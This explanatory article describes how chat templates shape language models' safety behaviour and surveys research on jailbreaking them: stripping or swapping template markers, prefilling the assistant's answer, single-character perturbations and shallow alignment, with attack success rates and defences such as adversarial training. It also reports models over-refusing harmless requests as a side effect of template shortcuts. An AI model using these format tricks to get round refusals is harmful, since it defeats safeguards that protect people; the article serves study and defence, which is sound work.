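# Chat templates and the safety behaviours of language models that depend on them

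## How a conversation is turned into one sequence of tokens

A chat template is the fixed layout that software uses to turn a list of messages into the single sequence of text a language model reads. Developers train chat assistants on conversations in such a layout, with reserved markers that show who is speaking and where each message ends. Safety training uses the same layout to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests and to put an operator's instructions above a stranger's. Some of this behaviour weakens when the same request arrives in another form.

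### Tokens and base models

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are units such as a word or a piece of a word (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025). *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), an explainer from the security company HiddenLayer, splits "You are a helpful chatbot." into seven tokens, with two for "chatbot" and one for the full stop. Every token has a number. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the sentence "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight numbers, beginning with 17, 659, 220 and 17 again. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which has 196,608 entries in the 102-billion-parameter model described in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026).

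A language model takes the tokens so far, x₁ … xₙ, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This loop produces all of the model's text, including its refusals. It continues until the text reaches a maximum length or the model produces an end-of-sequence token (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *ChatBug*).

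A base model has learned only to predict how text continues, from a very large body of text. When Yeung gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the single word "Hello!", the model continued the text with whatever seemed likely to come next instead of returning the greeting. A base model may follow a question with an answer, because some documents continue that way, but it may also follow it with a second question or the rest of a forum post. To get useful work from a base model, users have to write the opening of a document whose natural continuation is the thing they want.

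Fine-tuning, a second and much smaller round of training, turns the model into an assistant. Developers collect conversations in which an assistant replies well, put them all in one format, and train the model to continue them. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many public models, stresses that the model still continues a sequence of tokens. But the sequence now looks like a transcript that has just reached the assistant's turn, and the most likely continuation is a helpful reply.

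The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that every training stage after pre-training relies on the chat format, from the first examples of good answers to the later stages that reward preferred ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an openly documented model family, lists five such stages, all of which train on conversations in the same format. The last stage aligns the model with a written charter.

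### One conversation in ChatML

OpenAI introduced the best-known template, Chat Markup Language (ChatML), with its ChatGPT API in March 2023. The new models took a sequence of messages instead of the unstructured text that earlier GPT models had taken. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* explained that software still converted these messages into tokens before they reached the model.

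*openai's chat markup language*, by the GitHub user edwardzjl (2023), preserves a copy of an example from OpenAI's documentation. A user asks "How are you", the assistant replies "I am doing well!", and the user asks "How are you now?". To write this in ChatML, software starts the first message with a reserved token, followed by the word "user", a line break, the question, and a second reserved token that closes the message. The reply is wrapped the same way, with "assistant" in place of "user", and the second question is formatted like the first. To get the next reply, the software opens another message, writes "assistant", and leaves the rest for the model to complete.

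Jiang and colleagues give a compact notation for a prompt with one user message:

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

The sign ⊕ means that one piece of the sequence follows another. The start marker is b and the end marker is e; r₁ names the user, r₂ names the assistant, and m is the message itself. With a₁ for the assistant's first reply, and with line breaks left out, the whole conversation above is

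b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m₁ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ a₁ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m₂ ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

OpenAI's original also opens with a system message, which holds the operator's instructions. In this case, the message contains the model's name, an instruction to answer concisely and the date.

In the short formula, the user supplies only m, and software adds the other five pieces. Control tokens are reserved vocabulary items, such as b and e, and a role is the labelled source of a piece of text. In ChatML, the role name is an ordinary word that gets its meaning from its position right after b, while other templates have a separate marker for each role. Even closely related models can use different templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct marks where the user's instructions begin and end, while Zephyr-7B marks each speaker by name. Hugging Face warns that either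 model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

The last three pieces, e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂, form the template region, which lies between the end of the user's message and the first token of the answer. Hugging Face notes that if software leaves out b ⊕ r₂, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, much as a base model would. A chat model also learns to produce a closing token when its message is complete, and the software stops generation at that token.

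### From typed labels to reserved tokens

Before ChatML, developers often marked speakers with ordinary text. An example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a popular training library, uses a dataset whose turns begin with the labels "Human" and "Assistant". This format is simple and resembles the many interviews and scripts in a base model's training data. But a user who types one of these labels inside a message produces the same tokens as the software, so the model cannot reliably tell the two apart.

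Reserved tokens were meant to fix that. The ChatML document said that the format makes the source of each piece of text explicit, especially the boundary between human and AI text, and that this offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections. A prompt injection is text from a less trusted source that a model obeys as if a more trusted source had written it. In the recommended version of ChatML, software handled markers and text as separate kinds of item, so that only the software could place a marker. The document also showed the conversation as a single typed string, but called that version unsafe. It compared the danger to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. How well the separation works in practice depends on the tokenizer.

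The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same change. The first version of the PLaMo models separated messages with a typed heading mark, and the second replaced it with a dedicated token, using ChatML as a reference. The developers also included the new token in some pre-training data, including questions and answers, so the model's training on it began before fine-tuning.

The list of roles has since grown. Assistants that search the web or run code need a tool role for the results. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need a place to put those steps. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss, called harmony, has five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool) and divides the assistant's output into channels, one of them for reasoning. OpenAI advises against showing that channel to end users, because it did not train the reasoning to the same safety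 standard as the final answers.

In Harmony, system messages rank highest, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages, and the model should follow the higher-ranked message when instructions conflict. A trained order of priority like this is called an instruction hierarchy. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what each label is meant to convey. User text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. Reasoning is the model's own, and the model should act on its conclusions. Tool output is material the model should use, but it should never obey instructions there. The model still receives all of this, including the labels, as one continuous stream of tokens.

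### What training covers and what users can send

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number called the loss. In pre-training every token counts: the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Fine-tuning on conversations usually counts only the assistant's tokens. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in slightly different symbols is

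L = −(1/W) Σₜ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is 1 if token t belongs to the assistant and 0 if it belongs to the user, the system message or a tool, and W is the number of assistant tokens. Setting the other tokens' weights to 0 is called loss masking. The model still uses the masked text as context for the answer, but it isn't trained to write that text.

As *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes it, software lays out everything up to the assistant's turn, measures its length in tokens, and sets the training program to ignore every position before that point. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) covers two versions of one model. The plain version is trained on every assistant turn in a conversation, while each training sample for the reasoning version counts only one turn and its reasoning. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, assistant-only loss is an option that the developer switches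 on, so it is usual but not universal.

In the notation above, fine-tuning raises the probability of a good answer given b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂. The loss has no term for the same m on its own, or for m between some other model's markers. The model's behaviour on those inputs depends on how far its training generalises.

A model is trained on inputs that follow a rigid chat template, but users don't have to follow it. Jiang and colleagues focus on this asymmetry, and they found eight well-known models open to attacks that exploit it. How much freedom users have depends on how they access the model. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the user controls the entire input and can send a raw prompt, meaning text without the chat template. OpenAI's documentation warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly outside the harmony format, but nothing in the weights enforces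 this format. On a hosted service, the provider's software normally applies the template, which rules out some of these options but may leave others. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets developers send "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated.

### Format-dependent behaviour

A behaviour is format-dependent if its rate changes when the layout around a message m changes but m and the model's weights stay the same.

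*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) measured how chat templates affect the disclaimers that chat models attach to statements about themselves, such as "I'm just an AI". It tested eight open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters under three conditions: the base model, the fine-tuned model with plain text, and the fine-tuned model with its chat template. On questions that invited the model to talk about itself, disclaimers appeared in 12% of answers from the base models, 36% from the fine-tuned models without a template and 53% with one. With the template, claims to feel or experience something fell from 15% to 1%.

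So fine-tuning accounts for 24 percentage points of the rise even without the template, and using the template adds another 17. There is no reason to expect the same split for other behaviours. Maczan used only ten self-reference prompts, though he repeated each one ten times per model and condition, and the direction of the effect was the same in all eight models.

Removing the whole template is an imprecise test because it removes both the markers and any sign that an assistant should speak next. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) instead replaces the trained template with typed "User" and "Assistant" labels and puts five neutral factual exchanges before the test question, which keeps the roles clear without the familiar markers. Removing one component at a time is more precise. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) did this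 for models that had become less safe after training on another model's outputs. Individual components changed how much safety the models lost, but no single control token explained the loss across three model families.

Three trained behaviours matter most for safety here. The first is refusing harmful requests, which researchers have studied most. The second is ranking instructions by source, which depends on the template almost by definition because the template's markers show where each instruction came from. The third, less obvious behaviour is that a chat model seldom recites passages from its training data, although its base model learned by predicting those passages and may still be able to reproduce them.

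### Two ways to score an attack

The usual measure of refusals is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. There are two common ways to decide whether an answer is harmful, and Jiang and colleagues report both. One searches the answer for stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. The other has a second language model judge whether the content is harmful. The phrase search takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it assumes that an answer without a refusal phrase complies with the request. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) states this assumption explicitly.

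That assumption can fail badly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight known attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests each. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. Phrase search counted it as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), but a judge model counted only 4 successes (2.7%). The judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it was, gave refusals a zero, and counted a success only above the midpoint of the combined scale. The researchers read 50 of the final answers and found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but just translated the request back into English.

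The choice of judge can also change which model appears weaker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based scorer, but 64% and 36% when scored by a ChatGPT judge.

The ASR also depends on the number of answers per request. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests without any attack. With one answer per request, the ASR was 0% by both the phrase search and the judge. When they generated 100 answers per request and counted a request as a success if any answer passed, the ASR was 100% by the phrase search and 50% by the judge. Some of the extra answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

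When a test changes the format by giving a chat model a raw prompt, the model may ramble or extend the user's question instead of answering it. A search for refusal phrases will count that output as a successful attack. A high attack success rate (ASR) based only on such a search therefore shows that refusals disappeared, but a judge or a person has to read the answers to establish that harmful help replaced them.

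## What happens when the chat markers are removed or replaced

Jiang and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of this problem in *ChatBug*, posted in June 2024 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They tested four open-weight models (Vicuna 7B v1.5, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct) and four hosted ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus). All eight date from 2023 or early 2024, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to those of today's flagship models. The design remains more useful than the results because it sends the same requests through several layouts and scores every answer in two ways.

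The requests are the 520 instructions in AdvBench, a public test set meant to provoke harmful answers. For a baseline, Jiang and colleagues sent each request in the model's own template. They then changed the layout in two ways. In a format mismatch, the message m stays the same and the pieces around it change:

x′ = b′ ⊕ r₁′ ⊕ m ⊕ e′ ⊕ b′ ⊕ r₂′

The pieces with a prime may be empty or may come from another model's template. In a message overflow, the template stays intact, but the user's text runs past the end of the message and into the space for the assistant's answer:

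x′ = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ s

Here s is a short opening for the answer, which the model then continues. Llama Guard 2 is the judge model, used alongside the phrase search.

### Removing every marker

The table shows how the open-weight models responded to format mismatches. Each cell gives two attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent, the first measured by phrase search and the second by the judge.

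| Model | Its own template | No markers at all | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.6 / 3.7 | 90.6 / 40.4 | 52.3 / 37.9 | (its own) |
| Mistral | 24.0 / 22.9 | 65.2 / 55.6 | 12.9 / 9.0 | 10.8 / 4.6 |
| Llama 2 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 12.7 | 5.6 / 3.3 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 65.4 / 50.0 | 1.3 / 0.2 | 1.2 / 1.5 |

Without markers, Vicuna refused less than a tenth of the requests. The judge found harmful content in 40.4% of its answers, so roughly half of the requests got an answer that was neither a refusal nor harmful. Llama 3 kept more of its refusals than Vicuna did, but it gave harmful answers to half of the requests, up from none with its own template.

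Llama 2 Chat was the least affected. Its phrase-search ASR rose by 17 points, while Vicuna's rose by 85, even though both models come from the same base model and share a tokenizer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary cannot explain the effect. The explanation is probably fine-tuning, which differs between the two models.

Other attacks can push Llama 2 above 17% too. GPTFuzzer, a program that automatically rewrites attack prompts, had an ASR of 9.0% on Llama 2 with the normal template and 99.2% without markers. The judge's figures were 7.3% and 83.3%. Llama 2 resisted rewritten prompts and missing markers fairly well separately, but hardly at all when they were combined.

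GPT-3.5 was the only hosted model that could be tested this way, because Microsoft's Azure service let customers write the whole prompt. Its attack success rate rose from 9.6% to 86.5% when measured by phrase search, and from 6.3% to 76.9% when measured by the judge.

Jiang and colleagues also compared how likely the opening of a harmful answer was with and without the markers, using 50 requests. Removing the markers raised the probability of the first ten tokens by a factor of about 10 billion on average. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a tenfold rise at each of the ten tokens is enough to produce an increase this large.

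### Another model's markers

Replacing Llama 3's chat template with another model's barely weakens its refusals. The phrase-search attack success rate was 1.1% with Llama 3's own template, 1.3% with ChatML and 1.2% with Vicuna's. If refusal depended on the exact control tokens, another model's template should do about as much damage as no template. Jiang and colleagues take these results to mean that safety training transfers between templates.

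All four tokenizers split ChatML's start and end markers into ordinary fragments, so Llama 3 received typed punctuation and the words "user" and "assistant" instead of its reserved markers. Vicuna's template also consists of typed labels. Unlike a bare request, both layouts still look like a conversation in which an assistant is about to reply. The most likely explanation is that Llama 3 learned to refuse when it is about to answer as an assistant, and that typed labels are enough to create that context.

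Mistral refused more often in both foreign templates than in its own. In Vicuna's template, its ASR fell from 24.0% to 10.8% and the judge's figure fell from 22.9% to 4.6%, so more than the wording of its responses changed. This may be because Mistral's own template marks the user's instructions without naming an assistant, while both replacements name one. Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

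Vicuna is the exception. Replacing its usual chat markers with ChatML raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 5.6% to 52.3%. The ASR measured by the judge was 37.9%, almost as high as without any markers. Vicuna's refusals seem to depend on something much closer to the labels used in its training.

Tests on later models also show that the transfer is not universal. *TemplateFuzz* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mismatch tests on six small open-weight models. Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.5% with no markers, but 37.5% and 56.7% in the two foreign templates, so for this model the wrong template was much worse than none.

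*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* reports a similar case. It took apart the templates of the original chat models as well as those of the further-trained models. The requests came from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, which has its own judge model. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| What the model received | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B |
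|---|---|---|---|
| Full template | 12.2 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| Template without boundary tokens | 16.4 | 15.7 | 32.4 |
| Template without role markers | 22.3 | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Request alone | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

Llama is most harmful when the whole template is removed, as one might expect. None of the changes affects Gemma much. Qwen is most harmful when the template keeps its boundary tokens but no longer names the speakers. This is a guess, but a model may have learned to treat a bare request with some caution and never have seen a partly formatted conversation. Keeping more of the template therefore does not always lead to more refusals.

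### Text in the assistant's field

Message overflow worked better than removing the markers on every open-weight model in *ChatBug*, at least with the most effective prefill (opening words supplied by someone other than the model). Jiang and colleagues tried one generic prefill, one matched to each request, and a set of five per request written by an unrestricted model. On Llama 3, the phrase-search ASR was 92.1%, 98.3% and 100% respectively, and the judge agreed in at least 84% of cases each time. Llama 2 was again more resistant, with 46.0%, 32.5% and 51.0%.

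The attack also worked on the hosted models. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest attack success rates on the matched prefills, at 22.5% by phrase search and 11.0% by the judge, but the set of five raised these to 68.3% and 48.1%. For Gemini Pro, the same set gave 95.0% and 91.0%. These tests kept every marker in its proper place, so recognising the format does not protect the model. Later studies have tested prefills on many more models.

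A prefill can also be as short as one meaningless character. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) added one whitespace or punctuation character to the end of the template, just before the answer. They used 100 AdvBench requests and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. When they checked 80 answers by hand, that rule was right for 74.

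With the most effective character, the attack success rate rose from 3% to 100% on Vicuna-7B, from 1% to 92% on the original Llama-7B and from 21% to 58% on Mistral-7B. Larger models were also vulnerable, with Qwen2-72B rising from 0% to 37%. But Llama 2 stayed at 0% and Llama 3 only reached 3%. This character did not raise the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-3.5 Turbo, but other single characters raised it from 0% to as much as 33% for Claude and from 19% to as much as 58% for GPT-3.5.

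Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to what usually follows the character in text. Tokenizers merge common characters with their neighbours, so this one is rarely a token by itself. In 10,000 samples of web text, a number followed the lone token at least 96% of the time for five of six tokenizers. A model that has just read the token therefore tends to start a numbered list, which is an unlikely way to begin a refusal.

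Some models' answers fit this account. After the extra character, 82% of Vicuna's answers and 97% of Mistral's began with a number, and none had before. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, which kept refusing, the most likely next tokens barely changed. But the original Llama-7B and ChatGLM-6B also lost most of their refusals, and their answers did not start with numbers. The more general point, that the extra character changes the first token of the answer and the rest follows from it, also applies to these two models.

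### Newer models

Shen and colleagues provide the most useful update on plain removal of the template by repeating the test. They counted meaningless or repetitive output as a failed attack, which avoids the worst problem with phrase search. With the normal template, all but one of their models gave harmful answers to less than 3% of the AdvBench requests. Without markers, the rate for Llama 3 was 67.1%, close to the 65.4% in *ChatBug*. The rate was 21.5% for the newer Gemma3-4B, 12.5% for Qwen3-8B and 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

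The effect on safety is smaller in the newer models on that list, but it has not gone away. Removing the template also makes the models less accurate. On 1,140 multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test, it cut Llama 3's accuracy by 30% and Qwen2.5-7B's by 23%.

*TemplateFuzz* introduces an automated search over changes to individual parts of the chat template. When it could use its five best templates, the search reached an average attack success rate of 98.2% across twelve open-weight models. A low attack success rate when the markers are simply removed therefore does not mean that a model is safe under every altered format.

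*Bypassing Gemma and Qwen safety with raw strings*, a January 2026 blog post by teendifferent, reports an informal test on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Without the template, refusals fell from 100% to 60% for Gemma-3-1B and from 80% to 40% for Qwen3-1.7B, while SmolLM2-1.7B refused nothing. All of these rates are multiples of 20%, so the test may have used as few as five prompts per model, in which case one changed answer would move a rate by 20 points. The direction agrees with the larger studies, but the exact size of each drop is unreliable.

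teendifferent concluded that safety in these models relies almost entirely on the chat template. The numbers do not support "almost entirely". Gemma still refused three requests in five without it.

### Refusals before fine-tuning

Some refusals may survive without the template because models can learn to refuse before they are fine-tuned on the chat format. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested the common assumption that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. They sent 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and the original LLaMA 7B. On average the base models refused 48% of them, against 90% for the matching chat models. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the content and not just failing to answer.

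Chatbot answers in modern pre-training data could explain why the base models refuse. Readers of the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's data, and that the data for Qwen2, the successor to one of the tested models, included instructions and synthetic text. But LLaMA, whose web data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some claimed not to understand the request. Kissane and colleagues also found that the same internal direction controls refusal in the base and chat versions of Qwen and Gemma, but not clearly in LLaMA.

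These results refute the idea that refusal begins with the template, but they do not show that refusal is independent of format, because the base models also received their requests in a dialogue layout. Qwen's requests used the template of its chat version, Gemma's used a slightly altered chat template, and LLaMA's used plain-text labels for the user and assistant. A refusal is a fairly natural next line in a document where someone asks an assistant for something criminal.

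A follow-up test in the comments shows how much the surrounding text can affect refusals. Pythia-12B, whose training data is public, refused 13% of harmful requests when typed labels were the only sign of a conversation. With no further training, it refused 100% when the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, though in many cases it claimed to be unable to do the task.

This fits what happened to Llama 3 in *ChatBug*. Pre-training gives a model some tendency to refuse when it is in the role of an assistant, and fine-tuning makes that tendency much stronger. The template is the usual way to get the model to take that role. Typed labels can often do the same, but a request with neither template nor labels often fails to.

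### Training against altered formats

Jiang and colleagues tried three countermeasures on Vicuna, the model with the highest average attack success rate (ASR). Self-Reminder adds instructions to behave responsibly before and after the request. It cut the phrase-search ASR without markers from 90.6% to 23.3%, but a generic prefill still worked 78.8% of the time. SafeDecoding uses a second, safety-tuned model to shift next-token probabilities. It lowered the phrase-search ASR without markers to 75.4%, but the share of answers the judge found harmful rose from 40.4% to 55.0%.

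Adversarial training did much better. Jiang and colleagues put 60% of the AdvBench requests in altered layouts, paired each with a stock refusal and fine-tuned Vicuna on the result for 20 passes. On the other 40% of requests, the attack success rate was 0% both without markers and in ChatML, 1.9% with the generic prefill and 5.8% with the matched one.

The drawback was that Vicuna's score fell from 6.28 to 6.02 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following scored out of ten. Jiang and colleagues call this drop significant and note that it takes Vicuna from about the level of Llama-2-70B-chat to below Llama-2-7B-chat. That comparison is a fair reason to take the loss seriously, since small differences on this test can separate models of very different sizes.

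It is a weaker reason to think the loss is unavoidable. Self-Reminder changes no parameters and still lowered the score by 0.21 points. In further runs, Jiang and colleagues mixed ordinary instructions into the training data, and scores ranged from 5.26 to 6.36, with the best higher than the untrained Vicuna's. The range across choices of data and number of passes was therefore about four times the drop from the original defence, though each setting has only one reported score.

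MT-Bench may also miss the more important side effect. If every altered layout in the training data ends in a refusal, the model could learn to refuse any request in an unusual format, even a harmless one. A test of ordinary questions in the ordinary template would not reveal this, and *ChatBug* does not report how the trained model responds to harmless requests without markers.

The training and test requests come from one dataset, and the test uses the same broad kinds of deviation as the training. The near-zero ASR therefore shows that what the model learned carries over to new requests of a familiar type. It can't show whether this holds for layouts that were not included.

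Vicuna appears to have learned about the formats more or less one at a time. After only five passes, the attack success rate (ASR) was down to 1.3% without markers but was still 35.3% in ChatML. One mixed run brought the ASR without markers down to 0.6%, but its ASR in ChatML was 89.5%, far above the original model's 52.3%. The run with the best MT-Bench score still had an ASR of 33.3% in ChatML and 20.5% with the generic prefill.

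*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that tries to make the format matter less in general. The paper studies reasoning models and first traces how their safety comes to depend on the template during reinforcement learning that rewards safe answers. Over the first 40 training steps, the reward and the gap between the model's safety with and without its template rose quickly, and refusals of harmless requests also rose. Between steps 40 and 100, the gap narrowed but these refusals kept rising, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model reacting to sensitive words. After step 100, the reward was close to its maximum, so training had little left to correct.

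They describe the template as a shortcut, meaning a cue that is easier to learn than the intent behind a request. Harmless requests use the same template, so a model that relies on it should refuse too many of them, and this model did.

Their remedy computes the loss on each training example twice. The first pass is normal. In the second, a mask stops the model from attending to the template's tokens, so that only the request itself is visible. The fine-tuning loss is

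L = L(y | X) + α L(y | X₀)

where y is the desired answer, X is the full input, X₀ is the same input with the template hidden, and α sets the weight of the second term. During reinforcement learning, the second term applies only to answers that a judge has already scored as safe. The training data also includes harmless requests that contain the words most likely to set off a refusal, paired with helpful answers.

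Training with the template hidden reduced the loss of safety after template removal by 72% at best in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. It also cut refusals of harmless requests by more than 58%, which suggests that a model can depend less on the format without becoming more reluctant in general. However, this training only prepares a model for a missing template, not for a foreign template or a prefill.

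### Does any of this matter for open-weight models?

When teendifferent's test appeared on the forum Hacker News, one commenter called such safeguards "completely pointless for open-weight models", because anyone who has the weights can remove them. The claim about removal is mostly right. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that a little fine-tuning or a change to a model's internal activations is often enough to bypass its refusals. Someone with the skills to do this and a private copy of the model gains nothing from leaving out the template.

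How easily a model loses its refusals depends on its training. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration (2025)* applied a common edit that removes the internal direction linked to refusal. Llama-3.3 and GLM-4 lost many of their refusals of harmful requests, but a model whose pre-training had combined filtered data, rewritten text, examples of refusals and safety labels kept most of its refusals. The study covers only this kind of edit, and a determined user could still retrain the model.

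The objection also assumes that the person who changes the format owns the weights. Many companies run services on open-weight models, and their customers can send messages but cannot edit the weights. If the service's software lets customers influence the format, it may be the only part of the system they can change. *ChatBug* shows with GPT-3.5 that a user can control the format without having access to the weights. The model's weights were closed, but Azure let users change its format, which was enough to raise the ASR to 86.5%.

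Developers can also leave out the template by mistake. In *Is this Normal?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asks why a model continued a harmless sentence about peaches with dangerous material. A reply suggests that the user's program had passed the sentence as plain text, which the software treats as a document to continue, instead of as a chat message. Nobody in the thread confirmed the cause. The person who replied ran the same sentence as plain text through a default chat model eleven times and got eleven different continuations, including a fantasy story, a list of recipes and a reading exercise, none of them dangerous. In a separate comparison on a smaller model, adding the template made the output look much more like an assistant's reply.

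The same omission can distort a safety test. The program lm-evaluation-harness can load chat models from Hugging Face, but it applies their templates only if the user sets an option. A developer who forgets to set it will measure the model's refusals in a different format from the one customers get, unless the finished product omits the template too. In that case, the developer will have no properly formatted result to compare with the product's.

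Poor documentation makes such errors more likely. Of the open models that Lin and colleagues studied, only Vicuna, Falcon, Llama 3 and ChatGLM had a paper describing the template used in fine-tuning, and several had no template configuration in their public download. Lin and colleagues discovered the single-character effect through a similar error of their own, when they accidentally added the character to the end of Vicuna's template in an unrelated experiment.

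## What happens when the user writes the start of the answer

In *ChatBug*, the most effective prefills weakened safety behaviour more than removing every marker did, even though they left the chat template intact. Prefills work because a language model continues whatever text it receives, and they are useful to developers for the same reason.

### Ordinary uses

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, a page of developer documentation, recommends prefills mainly for controlling the format of an answer. Suppose a program needs a product's name, size, price and colour as JSON, a data format that software can read. A reply that starts with a friendly sentence will break the program. If the developer supplies the opening brace, the model goes straight to the data, because an introduction makes little sense after a brace. Anthropic also suggests starting each reply with a character's name in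 brackets, which helps the model stay in character during a long role-play.

Developers can now do the first of these jobs without a prefill. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes a setting that forces a reply to match a layout the developer has defined. The Claude models current in April 2026 no longer accept prefills, according to Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026), but anyone who runs an open-weight model can still choose how its reply begins.

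### From P(y | x) to P(y | x, ŷ)

Let x be the whole prompt up to the point where the assistant's answer begins. The probability of an answer y with n tokens is a product with one factor per token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Normally, software starts by drawing the first token from P(y₁ | x). Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, describe a prefill as a change to this starting point. If the prefill ŷ has k tokens, the software skips the first k draws and begins with

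P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ)

The answer therefore comes from P(y | x, ŷ) instead of P(y | x). The model's weights have not changed, and nothing in the input shows that somebody else wrote ŷ, because the token sequence is the same as if the model had generated ŷ itself.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use an extreme example to show how this can defeat safety training. Let h be a harmful answer, h₁ its first token and h₂₊ the rest. Then

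P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂₊ | x, h₁)

Training can reduce this product to 0 by reducing the first factor to 0, even if the second is still 1. Suppose instead that a model starts the harmful answer with probability 0.01 and, once started, finishes it with probability 0.9. An ordinary request then produces the harmful answer 0.9% of the time. Prefilling h₁ removes the first factor and raises the rate to 90%. A safety test that uses only ordinary requests can't distinguish this model from one that would also stop after h₁.

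### Shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues call a model's safety alignment shallow if safety training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of its answers. Such a change can be enough to produce refusals because they tend to start with the same words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock phrases.

Even a base model becomes much safer if its answer starts with a refusal phrase. The most effective phrase cut the rate of harmful answers to the instructions from 68.6% to 2.1% for the base version of Llama 2 7B, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base version of Gemma 7B. In ordinary text, people who say they cannot do something rarely go on to do it, and base models learn this pattern in pre-training. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut and teach the model only how to begin a refusal.

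To see whether chat models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared them with their base models one token at a time. Both models read the same harmful instruction and the same harmful answer up to some position, and each then assigned probabilities to the next token. If p is the chat model's distribution and q is the base model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

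where v runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the two models agree completely. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. After a short stretch of harmful text, the chat model was predicting the rest much as its base model would.

This curve may also have another explanation, because a long passage of text narrows down the next word and so makes any two models' predictions more alike. Prefills are a more direct test. When the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the attack success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat was 42.1%. Another 35 tokens raised it only to 57.0%, so most of the effect came from the first 5.

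Models also very rarely start refusing later in an answer. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, sent 800 attack prompts to Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model began a refusal within its first five tokens in 478 cases and after that point in only 2.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers don't start with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from.

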